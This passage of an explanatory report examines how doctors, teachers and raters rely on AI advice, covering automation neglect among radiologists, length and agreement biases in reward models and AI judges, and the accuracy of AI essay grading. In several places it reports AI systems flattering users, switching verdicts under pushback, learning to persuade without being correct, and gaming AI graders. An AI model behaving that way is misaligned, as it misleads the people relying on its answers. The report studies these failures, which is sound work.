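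Shaw and Nave's participants relied less on wrong advice when they were paid and given immediate feedback, but their feedback was much easier to use than the physicians'. A puzzle answer can be marked right or wrong, whereas a patient who recovers after taking a drug might have recovered anyway. To see that the labels were useless, the physicians had to compare recovery rates with and without the drug in both groups, but they gave the drug to most patients labelled highly sensitive and so saw few of them go untreated. The disease was also invented, so their medical knowledge was little help. The experiments show that a medical qualification does not by itself make people good at this kind of inference, but doctors might do better with diseases they know.

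Physicians who thought the AI more reliable did not follow its labels more closely. This goes against the prediction that people rely more on sources they consider expert, and against Shaw and Nave's finding that people who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong advice. Vinas and colleagues measured perceived reliability with a single question after the task, which may have been too crude to detect an effect.

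### Why a better AI did not help radiologists

Experts can also get too little from an AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists examine chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimate of the probability that each condition was present. Separately, they varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history, since the AI had seen only the X-ray. They measured accuracy against the judgments of five experienced chest radiologists.

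By this standard the AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at telling patients with a condition from those without it. Seeing its predictions brought the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they were no more accurate with it than without it. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. A bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, which suggests that the problem was not a lack of effort.

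To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how each radiologist combined the two sources. The model uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4:

log of final odds = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log of the radiologist's own odds)

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds. For someone who combines the sources perfectly, *b* and *d* are both 1, and the AI's evidence includes only information she doesn't already have. In the version that fitted best, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect.

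Underweighting good advice wastes it, but that can't explain why the AI made some judgements worse, because a radiologist who moves only part of the way towards the right answer still ends up closer to it. Radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own opinion, although both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts a patient's chance at 20%. The AI puts it at 40%, which is 6 times the odds implied by the 10% starting point. If the radiologist treats the AI's prediction as new evidence, even giving it a weight of 0.26 multiplies her odds by about 1.6 and raises her estimate to 28%. But if the AI was responding to the same shadow, she has counted the shadow twice and should have stayed near 20%.

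The radiologists behaved much like this. When the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, although the best use of the information would have been to lower them. In 22.5% of all assessments, ignoring the overlap led them to adjust their estimates in the wrong direction, and in those cases the AI made them less accurate. They became more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

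The AI was an image classifier that gave only probabilities, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for generative AI. A language model's explanation might show a radiologist that the model had detected the same shadow she had, which could keep her from counting it twice, but a persuasive description of the shadow might make her more likely to do so.

### How experts err in both directions

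Experts' knowledge helps them catch errors, but they can also be confident enough to reject good advice. Logg and colleagues found that lay people favoured algorithms, but that professionals who regularly make forecasts relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that algorithm aversion is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

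Confidence is a good reason to ignore advice only if the confident person is usually right. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) compares the average confidence of each of Agarwal's 227 radiologists with their accuracy when working without AI. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more from the AI. Less accurate radiologists also gained more, once Martin controlled for this match. The effects were small, at 0.5 and 0.7 percentage points for a typical difference between radiologists, and the first was not statistically significant under another common measure of how well confidence matches accuracy.

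Self-rated knowledge may also affect whether people consider explanations of an answer's quality at all. In Łajewska and Balog's *Trust Me on This* (2026), 21 online workers compared pairs of AI answers, one better than the other, before and after seeing truthful explanations. Some workers who felt confident about the topic dismissed or overlooked the explanations. Łajewska and Balog did not measure what participants knew, so it is unclear whether that confidence was justified.

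Routine leads to the opposite error, too much deference. Vinas and colleagues note that most physicians learn to work within established guidelines and classification systems and not challenge them without a strong reason. This is usually sensible, because the people who design such systems tend to have more data than any one doctor. But a doctor may defer in the same way to an AI's label that nobody has tested as thoroughly.

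Columbia DBMI reports that even physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. A doctor who reads the suggestion first may look mainly for signs that it is right, and so be less likely to use her knowledge to find an error.

The same doctor can therefore make opposite errors in one morning. She may accept a wrong report because the last fifty were fine, then reject a correct one because it contradicts a diagnosis she feels sure of. Her overall acceptance rate could still look reasonable because the two errors offset each other.

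### When the AI knows more than its reviewer

Human review becomes harder to justify when the AI is better at the task than the expert. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) asked 50 physicians to diagnose written cases and gave half of the physicians access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points above the physicians who worked without it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues later ran a trial with 70 clinicians, described in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. The AI alone scored about 90%, which was not statistically different from the score of clinicians who worked with it. Better ways of working together may therefore close the gap between doctors who use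 the AI and the AI alone, but the doctors did not clearly improve on the AI in either trial.

A reviewer makes results worse if she spoils more correct answers than she fixes wrong ones. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 cases right, and a reviewer corrects 60% of its errors. She fixes 12 cases, so her review helps as long as she spoils fewer than 12 of the 80 correct answers, or 15%. If the AI gets 95 right, the same reviewer fixes only 3 cases, and her review does harm if she spoils more than 3 of the 95, or about 3%. She therefore has to be much more careful about overruling the more accurate AI, even though she is just as good at spotting errors.

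When the AI is more accurate than the expert, a disagreement is also more likely to be the expert's mistake. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the AI is right 95% of the time and a doctor 85%, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree on 18.5% of questions, and the AI will be right in 77% of those disagreements. The doctor may feel just as certain when she is wrong as when she is right. She is then in nearly the same position as Goldman's novice, and the AI's track record may be a better guide than her own judgment of its reasons.

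Agarwal and colleagues calculated how a hospital should divide cases between radiologists and AI, given how radiologists actually used the AI. They found that either the AI or the radiologist should decide most cases alone, and that radiologists should seldom see the AI's prediction before deciding. If missed diagnoses are serious enough, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, mainly those where the AI is uncertain. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own assessment, many more cases would go to a radiologist using the AI.

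A doctor who is worse than the AI at reading X-rays may still have information that the AI doesn't. In Agarwal and colleagues' example, a cloudy patch on the lung could be fluid, pus or blood. Pneumonia is more likely if the patient has a persistent cough, and cancer is more likely if not. The AI in their experiment didn't have the patient's history, so a doctor who overruled it because of a cough was using evidence it lacked. If she overruled it because the patch looked different to her, she was relying on her own reading of the X-ray, a task the AI did better than most radiologists.

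## When users' ratings train and rank AI models

Developers collect people's comparisons between AI answers and train their models to produce the kind that people choose. If people who can't check the answers choose the longer or more confident one, training may make assistants wordier or more confident without making them more accurate.

### From comparisons to training

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, divides it into three parts:

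1. People known as raters or annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to score answers so that the scores predict which one people will choose.
3. The assistant writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Raters compare answers because comparing is often easier and more reliable than scoring. One rater may give an answer 7 out of 10 and another may give it 5, even if both would choose it. Some methods skip the reward model, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes, but they still train on human preferences.

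Reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which rA and rB are the scores of answers A and B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The predicted chance that an answer wins depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

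The same formula can rank chatbots from users' votes by giving one score to each chatbot instead of each answer. Anything that influences the votes can then affect the ranking. On the French site compar:IA, for example, the same text got fewer votes when it appeared all at once, so a chatbot could lose rank because of how the site displayed its answers.

### How a small bias grows

Suppose raters judge quality well but add 0.5 to the score of the longer of two answers. If the answers are equally good, the longer one scores 0.5 higher and wins 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)) = 62% of the time. If the longer one is worse by 0.3, it still scores 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 higher and wins 55% of the time.

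The reward model learns from users' choices, not their reasons. When longer answers win 62% of comparisons between equally good answers, the model fits the data best by scoring the longer answers 0.5 higher, as if length were part of quality.

Training then exaggerates the bias. Raters chose the shorter, better answer 45% of the time, but a reward model that has learned their preferences scores the longer one higher every time, so an assistant that always wrote the higher-scoring answer would always write the longer, worse one.

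Developers limit this by penalising the assistant for drifting too far from how it wrote before. Under the usual penalty, full training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(score gap / β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, a gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds by exp(2), or about 7.4. An assistant that used to write the two answers equally often would then write the longer, worse one 88% of the time.

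Padding an answer is also easier than making it accurate, because an assistant can add a paragraph to any answer without having the facts needed to correct its errors.

Raters reward an answer for being correct only if they notice that it is. Kim and colleagues' participants rated explanations of right and wrong answers almost identically. If raters do the same, being right adds almost nothing to an answer's score. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites earlier research in which training on ratings taught models to mislead people by making answers more convincing but no more correct.

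### How firmly raters hold their preferences

Wu also tested how well raters know their own preferences. Fifty people chose the better of two AI answers and then explained their choice. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice. They noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant chose a sensible account of why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

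Rating platforms record the original choice, so swaps like these would not normally corrupt the data. The participants couldn't see the two answers side by side when they explained their choice, and may have forgotten which was which. But people who will defend either answer probably had no strong reason for choosing one. The participants' choices matched the recorded preferences in a public set of comparisons 56% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

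Length may affect a reward model's scores more when raters' preferences are weak. Wu trained reward models on comparisons after reversing some of the recorded choices at random. In the smaller model, the correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with no reversals to 0.39 with half the choices reversed, which left no information about quality in the data. Reversing 30% of the choices did much more damage when they were the closest comparisons, where raters' preferences are likely to be weakest, than when they were the clearest ones.

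Developers who watch only a reward model's own scores might not notice the problem and might think its answers are improving. Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt. The model trained with half the choices reversed picked no better than chance, according to a reward model trained on the original data. But the scores it gave its own picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

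### Length bias in reward models and assistants

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem they used a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171 words), and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often with or without padding.

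All five models showed a length bias, but in different directions. The oldest did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length, but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded, so it was mostly responding to length. Several newer models penalised padding, so they more often scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. The example of raters who add 0.5 for length therefore fits older reward models better than current ones.

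The five models did all penalise expressions of doubt. Fein and colleagues began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Every model rated a wrong answer higher without these words than with them. Adding the words to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. This may be one reason assistants seldom express doubt, even though statements of uncertainty helped readers in the experiments by Steyvers's team.

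The reward models also gave higher scores to answers that agreed with the user. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the models otherwise got right, they scored that answer above the correct one between 24% and 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues did not test whether assistants learn these biases in training.

In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) measured needless length in AI assistants' answers. They gave 76 models 304 prompts that need only a short reply, such as a question with a one-word answer, a request for a one-line command, or just the word "help". For each prompt, they counted the characters a model wrote beyond a minimal sufficient answer.

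GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, wrote the least, with a typical excess of about 23 characters. GPT-5.2 had an excess of about 87 characters and still ranked ninth. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "Jupiter", while Claude Sonnet 4.5 also gave the planet's diameter and compared it with Earth.

Newer models tended to be slightly wordier, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21 across 57 models, which could easily be due to chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo had also been trained on human preferences, so such training does not have to make a model wordy. Borisov and colleagues did not test what caused the extra length, and some developers may want their assistants to explain more.

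### When people choose the shorter answer

People often don't want longer answers, which makes length matter more. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between answers to questions that need a detailed explanation. Nearly all came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the researchers inferred preferences from votes. They counted a later answer as preferred if it had a higher score than an earlier one, although voters may never have compared the two.

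Jahan and colleagues estimated how well nine qualities predicted people's choices in a sample of about 5,000 comparisons. Coherence had the largest positive weight, at 0.59, followed by completeness at 0.41 and conciseness at 0.17. People therefore seem to want complete answers without repetition. Longer answers can be more complete, which may explain part of the preference for length that other researchers find.

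Factual accuracy had a weight of only 0.05. This is consistent with most voters being unable to check the facts, but the weight could also be low because automated tools scored the qualities, and a tool that scores a quality poorly can make it seem unimportant.

GPT-4o also had to predict which answer people preferred, and it was right 69% of the time. In 248 of its 419 mistakes (59%), it picked the longer answer when people had chosen the shorter one. A similar share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's mistakes favored the longer answer, while Llama 4 Scout's mistakes were more evenly split.

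### AI judges in place of human raters

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model choose between answers instead. They can use its choices to train or rank other models. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models compare AI-written summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian.

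The longer summary won about 74% of decided comparisons, although winners averaged only 13 to 14 words longer than losers. Zarei and colleagues then had the models revise their summaries to about a tenth of the article's length, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%. If all pairs were alike, the Bradley-Terry formula would put the longer summary's advantage at about 1.05 points before the revision and 0.28 after it. A longer summary can cover more of the article, so it may have deserved some of those wins. The results can't show how many, because the study measured the judges' consistency and not whether people agreed with them.

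When the summaries were about equally long and judges had to name a winner, swapping the order of the two summaries changed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Judges tended to favour whichever summary was next to the article. Letting them declare a tie and having them reflect on each criterion before deciding reduced the inconsistency by 44% to 65%.

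AI judges also change their choices under pressure. Wu asked models to compare two answers, then correctly restated each model's choice and pushed it to switch. Across 13 models, the median rate of switching was 91%.

Padded answers are a better test of length bias than ordinary long answers, because padding adds nothing a judge could reasonably reward. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five AI judges 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. In other pairs, both answers had the same content, but one was plain prose and the other had formatting such as headings and bullet points. The scores below are the share of pairs in which a judge preferred the padded or formatted answer, minus the share in which it preferred the other.

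| Judge | Preference for filler | Preference for formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Llama and the two Gemini models rewarded filler, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter answer. Claude's preference comes from a difference of only six pairs, so it may be due to chance. All five judges could recognise useful length. When Soumik cut a thorough answer to about 40% of its length, they chose the complete version 88% to 100% of the time.

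In Jahan and colleagues' test, GPT-4o tended to choose longer answers than people did. Those answers usually contained extra material, so GPT-4o may overvalue additional content without favoring padding, which would reconcile this result with its neutrality.

For most AI judges, the preference for formatting was larger and harder to defend. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every AI judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are a small sample, and newer models have since replaced these judges, so anyone using an AI judge today would have to run a new test.

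### AI judges and their own work

An AI judge may also favour text that it wrote itself. The newsletter *AI Research Briefs* describes a 2025 study by Laurito and colleagues in which GPT-4 compared texts written by people with texts written by language models. It chose the AI-written product descriptions 87% to 88% of the time and the AI-written scientific abstracts 77% of the time. These figures alone don't prove bias, since the AI-written versions may have been better.

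This kind of bias would do the most harm on tasks that people do better than AI, because the judge would then reject the better answer. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test of six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 for a chart in Epoch's style. It produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while a human designer produced a simple one. A judge with the same standards for charts as Fable might count the clutter as thoroughness.

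A comment on the forum post *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* suggests a simple reason for self-preference. To judge an answer, a model in effect answers the question itself and checks whether the two answers agree, and two copies of the same model will agree more often than two different models. If a model's own answer to which single man-eating animal had the most victims is the Anopheles mosquito, it will approve that wrong answer and reject a person's correct answer, the Champawat tigress. A model judging its own copy therefore doesn't help catch the errors that both are prone to make.

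Familiar style may also affect reward models' scores. Fein and colleagues found that these scores correlated slightly with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1, though some were between 0.2 and 0.4 in size.

Zarei and colleagues found no overall sign that one of their AI judges, which had also written some of the summaries, favoured its own. But all the summaries came from AI systems and covered the same articles at nearly the same length, so the judge had fewer differences to tell them apart by than if it had been comparing AI work with human work.

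If developers train an assistant on the verdicts of a judge that shares its mistakes, the training will reward those mistakes. The assistant may also learn to get high ratings from the judge with answers that serve the user less well. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression, not a measurement, but it is consistent with what we would expect from such training.

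## Relying on AI to grade students' work

University staff have begun to mark essays and exams with general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, usually by giving the model the student's work and asking for a mark. A common argument for allowing this is that a teacher checks each mark before it counts. The check removes an error completely only if four things happen:

1. The teacher looks at the student's work and not just at the AI's mark.
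2. She notices that the mark is wrong.
3. She is willing to overrule the AI.
4. She moves the mark all the way to where it should be.

Teachers' checks can leave most of the AI's marking error in place even when teachers do fairly well at each step. As an invented example, suppose teachers look at 90% of the wrongly marked papers, notice the error in 80% of those, and overrule the AI in 90% of the cases where they notice. They would change about 65% of the wrong marks. If they moved those marks only halfway to the right value, checking would remove about a third of the total error.

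### Whether teachers look

Experiments on AI grading tend to show teachers the student's work, so there is little evidence on how often teachers look at that work when they use AI to grade in their ordinary jobs. In other experiments, people seldom looked at the evidence behind an answer. Ding and colleagues' participants, for example, inspected the citations for only about 10% of the answers that had any. Teachers may check more often because they have a professional duty to their students.

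Checking also uses up the time that AI grading is meant to save. AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, describes marking 60 handwritten midterm papers from a computer graphics course in Saudi Arabia with Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's Claude model work through files on its own. The marking took about 45 minutes, but Claude Code had instructions to flag any paper within two marks of a grade boundary, and it flagged 46 of the 60, mostly for that reason.

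Before entering any grades, AlGhamdi read the AI's report on every paper and spot-checked at least one paper for each type of question. Reading the report is much quicker than reading the paper, but a report can be convincing even when it misdescribes the student's answer. AlGhamdi had also marked 35 of the papers independently for the research, which a teacher hoping to save time would not do. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a January 2026 working paper from England's exams regulator, Ofqual, Williamson says it is challenging to add human review without cancelling out the efficiency gains.

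### An experiment with 1,339 teachers

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested what happens when teachers do check a suggested score. They showed 1,339 teachers across Greece a student's exercise in the teacher's own subject, with a suggested score of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that the score came from a human colleague and others that it came from an AI grader.

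The suggested score was always wrong. Each teacher saw an exercise with five parts and a list showing which parts the student had got right. The suggestion was too harsh for teachers who saw four right answers, where the fair score was 8, and too lenient for those who saw only one, where it was 2. Each teacher then gave their own score, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair score in either direction.

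| Fair score | Error in the suggested 5 | Average error left, human label | Average error left, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (suggestion too harsh) | 3 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 2 (suggestion too lenient) | 3 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers left more of the error in place if they thought the suggestion came from an AI. The unadjusted difference in averages was 0.20 points, or 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county, age, experience and other characteristics, Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 0.30 points, or 22% (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50 points). The 22% is their headline result, but the lower unadjusted figure suggests the true effect could well be smaller.

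When the suggested score was too lenient, there was no significant difference between the labels. The adjusted estimate was 0.11 points in the other direction, but its confidence interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41, so these data alone can't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh scores. A test on both cases together did show that the label mattered more when the score was too harsh.

Whether the suggested grade was labelled as human or AI had a small effect compared with the error that teachers left under either label. When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers removed about half of the three-point error (54% under the human label, 47% under the AI label). When it was too lenient, they removed less than half (36% and 40%). They left these errors even though they had a list of right and wrong answers and only needed to count them.

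Goulas and colleagues attribute this to anchoring on the suggested score. That is plausible, but no group graded the exercise without a suggestion, so we can't tell how much of the remaining error the suggestion caused. Some teachers may also have disagreed about what was fair. In their comments, several said that a grade should allow for illness, learning difficulties or a hard home life. One asked how to grade a girl who would be married off at 12 if she had to repeat a year. Kindness could explain why some scores stayed above 2, but not why others stayed below 8.

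The averages also don't show which step of the check failed. An average error of 1.5 could mean that half the teachers kept the 5 and the other half corrected it fully, or that everyone moved it halfway to the correct grade. A teacher who kept the 5 may have missed the mistake, or noticed it but not wanted to overrule a colleague or a machine.

### Why teachers let a harsh AI score stand

After grading, teachers rated the source of the suggested score from −5 to +5 on five qualities, including ability and sense of responsibility. They rated the AI well below the human colleague. The largest gaps, about two points, were for lenient scores. The gap in ability was smaller when scores were harsh, and Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness makes an AI grader seem competent. By their estimate, perceived ability accounts for 73% of the label's effect on harsh scores and perceived responsibility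 for 47%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because the two qualities overlap and the researchers analysed them separately.

This explanation is weakly supported. The paper reports that teachers thought the human colleague was more capable in both cases, but its analysis of harsh scores implies that they thought the AI was. If they rated the human higher, believing the AI was more capable can't explain why they deferred to it more. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a score, so someone who had just kept the 5 may have rated its source highly to justify that choice.

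The effect on harsh scores was clearest among teachers under 51 (0.46 points), those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44), those who teach humanities (0.53) and those who called themselves good with technology (0.49). It was small and not statistically significant among older teachers, science teachers, those with only a first degree and those less sure of their technical skills. However, finding a significant effect in one group and not in another doesn't show that the groups differ, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution because some of the confidence intervals overlap. If the pattern is real, the teachers most likely to adopt AI grading also correct it least.

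The teachers expressed doubts about letting AI grade. On the same scale from −5 to +5, they rated their willingness to let it grade at −1.03 on average and its ethical acceptability at −1.33. Yet they corrected its harsh scores less than they corrected a colleague's, so teachers who say they doubt AI may not check its grades carefully.

The student was imaginary, and the reward for completing the survey was a €0.50 donation to charity, so teachers might take more care over a real student's grade. But real papers don't come with a list of which answers are right, and a teacher may have to check dozens of them in an evening. Students may catch some of the harsh errors that teachers miss, since they have a reason to appeal a low mark but not to report one that is too high.

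### How accurate AI graders are

Weak checking would matter less if AI marks were nearly always right. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments that three UK universities had already marked. They used a fifth of the assignments to choose the best prompt for each model and tested the models on the other 608.

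UK universities mark out of 100 and sort the marks into classes: First (70 and above), upper second (60 to 69), lower second (50 to 59), Third (40 to 49) and fail. A weighted average of the three models' marks fell in the same class as the human mark for 63% of assignments at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, a May 2026 University of Cambridge press release about the same assignments, gives the range as 35 to 65%.

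These figures are less impressive than they look. At Cambridge, 53% of the test assignments had human marks in the 60s, so giving every assignment an upper second would have matched the human class that often. At Manchester Metropolitan, the same rule would have matched 36% of the time, slightly more often than the AI did, although it tended to give better assignments higher marks.

Human markers also disagree with each other. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier studies of similar work in which the correlation between two human markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. At Cambridge, the best model's marks had a correlation of 0.67 with the human marks, which is within that range. But at the other two universities, no single model had a correlation above 0.46.

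The best model differed between universities, and the best prompt differed between models. Across 27 versions of the prompt, Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks, while GPT's stayed between 8.8 and 9.5. Giving the models the university's full rubric improved none of them overall and made Gemini worse. The press release suggests that accuracy varied between universities because marks were more spread out at some than at others, but the later paper found that the mix of grades explained only about an eighth of the difference in average error between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge. A university therefore can't assume that a model tested elsewhere will do as well on its own students' work.

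All three models gave too many middling marks. Where human marks differed by 10 points, the AI marks typically differed by only 2.5 to 3. The models' combined mark was about 12 points too low for Firsts and about 12 points too high for work that people had marked below 50. Telling the models to avoid this did not help. Some of the pattern would appear even with a perfect AI marker, because some of the highest human marks were lucky and some of the lowest were unlucky. Nobody marked these assignments twice, so it is not possible to tell how much of the pattern is due to luck.

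*AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports the same pattern in a separate study of 50 bioscience essays. Two versions of ChatGPT marked weak essays too high and strong ones too low, and one AI mark differed from the human one by 40 out of 100. The AI's average marks were usually higher than the human ones, whereas in the psychology study they were lower, so adding or subtracting a few marks would not work as a general rule.

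Asking a second model to check the first would not help much either. The three models in the psychology study all erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments. Corsi and colleagues would expect 19% if the models' errors were independent. The models also agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human markers.

According to the University of Cambridge, the models were "oversensitive to linguistic features" and gave higher marks for length, a wide vocabulary and complex sentences. The later paper supports a milder version of this, because people also gave higher marks to longer assignments and richer vocabulary. Length, language measures and university together explained 39% of the variation in the AI marks but only 11% of the variation in the human marks. Complex sentences were the only feature that raised AI marks but not human marks. Students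 who write simply, perhaps because English is not their first language, could therefore lose marks for something their teachers don't penalise.

### How a high correlation can hide wrong grades

AlGhamdi got much better results from one of the same models, Claude Opus 4.6. On 20 of the handwritten papers, each marked out of 20, the AI's totals had a correlation of 0.97 with the human totals. The two totals differed by an average of 0.85 marks in either direction, and the AI's were on average 0.68 marks higher.

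A correlation measures how closely two sets of marks rise and fall together. It stays the same if one marker adds a mark to every paper or squeezes all the marks towards the middle. In the following invented example, when two papers' human marks differ by 10 points, their AI marks differ by 3, much as in the psychology study.

| Human mark | Human class | AI mark | AI class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | Third | 56 | Lower second |
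| 52 | Lower second | 59 | Lower second |
| 62 | Upper second | 62 | Upper second |
| 72 | First | 65 | Upper second |
| 82 | First | 68 | Upper second |

The correlation is exactly 1, but the AI puts three of the five students in the wrong class and awards no Firsts.

With a perfect correlation like this, a simple formula could stretch the AI's marks back to the right values. Real AI marks also contain other errors, which stretching enlarges. When Corsi and colleagues stretched Claude's marks to match the spread of the human ones, its average error was 7.6 marks, compared with 6.7 when they only added a fixed number of marks to each.

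Adding even a small, constant amount to every student's marks changes some grades. On the Saudi exam, students needed 10 marks to pass, 14 for a B and 17 for an A. The totals given by human graders averaged 11.45, with a standard deviation of 2.79. If those totals followed a bell curve, adding 0.68 to each would lift about one student in six over one of these boundaries, even though the raised totals would correlate perfectly with the originals.

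Totals can also hide errors that cancel out. At first, AlGhamdi and the AI differed by at least half a mark on 116 of the 440 items they both marked, or almost six per paper, although most questions were worth only one mark. The AI sometimes gave credit for a keyword when the student showed no understanding of it. It also misread crossed-out choices and was least reliable on drawings.

AlGhamdi settled some of these differences before calculating the correlation, changing seven of the AI's marks and eleven of the human ones. These changes included raising eight human marks to match the AI's, so the comparison revealed the teacher's mistakes as well as the AI's. This was possible because AlGhamdi had marked the papers without seeing the AI's marks, a safeguard that could also protect ordinary grading. In a separate set of 15 papers, where AlGhamdi changed nothing, the correlation was still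 0.95, but the AI's marks were 1.18 too high. Both sets are small, and AlGhamdi taught the course, marked the papers and wrote the study.

### What an official answer adds

The same model may have done much better on the exam in Saudi Arabia partly because the exam came with an answer key, whereas the psychology assignments had no single correct answer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) tested how an answer key affects grading, using 24 open-ended questions from national exams in Taiwan. Two cheaper models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, wrote answers and then graded all the answers. The rubrics contained the official answer where the exam board had published one, and often a list of criteria with the marks for each.

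With the rubrics, the choice of grading model hardly affected the scores. It accounted for 0.2% of the variation in scores, while the answer being graded accounted for 95.6%. More expensive models gave nearly the same scores as cheaper ones.

Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers rather than from disagreements or inconsistencies in the judging.

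| What the judges had | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Without the official answer, judges also gave scores that were higher by 7% of full marks, and those that reasoned for longer did better. A judge without the answer has to work it out, so its performance depends more on its own ability. The models still separated good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question they could solve themselves, but they gave different answers much more similar scores on questions they could check only against the key. AlGhamdi cites an experiment on medical students' short answers with a similar result. ChatGPT-4 marked more generously than people did, except when it had a rubric written for the particular question.

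The judges in Taiwan also showed no preference for longer answers, unlike many AI judges that compare answers without an answer key. One model's answers were more than twice as long as the other's but scored about the same.

Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are right. No human marker scored these answers, and AI models wrote all of them, so the test did not include the confused or half-finished work that students hand in. The only outside checks were blank papers, which always scored zero, and official answers, which scored 99% on average. Essays were a weak spot under every condition. The six sets of essays got almost the same scores, and Lin could not tell whether they were equally good or the judges could not distinguish them.

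A teacher who wants usable AI marks for short questions may therefore gain more from writing a reference answer than from paying for a better model. Essay questions may have no official answer. General criteria did not substitute for one in the psychology study, where the full rubric helped none of the models.

### AI-assisted feedback

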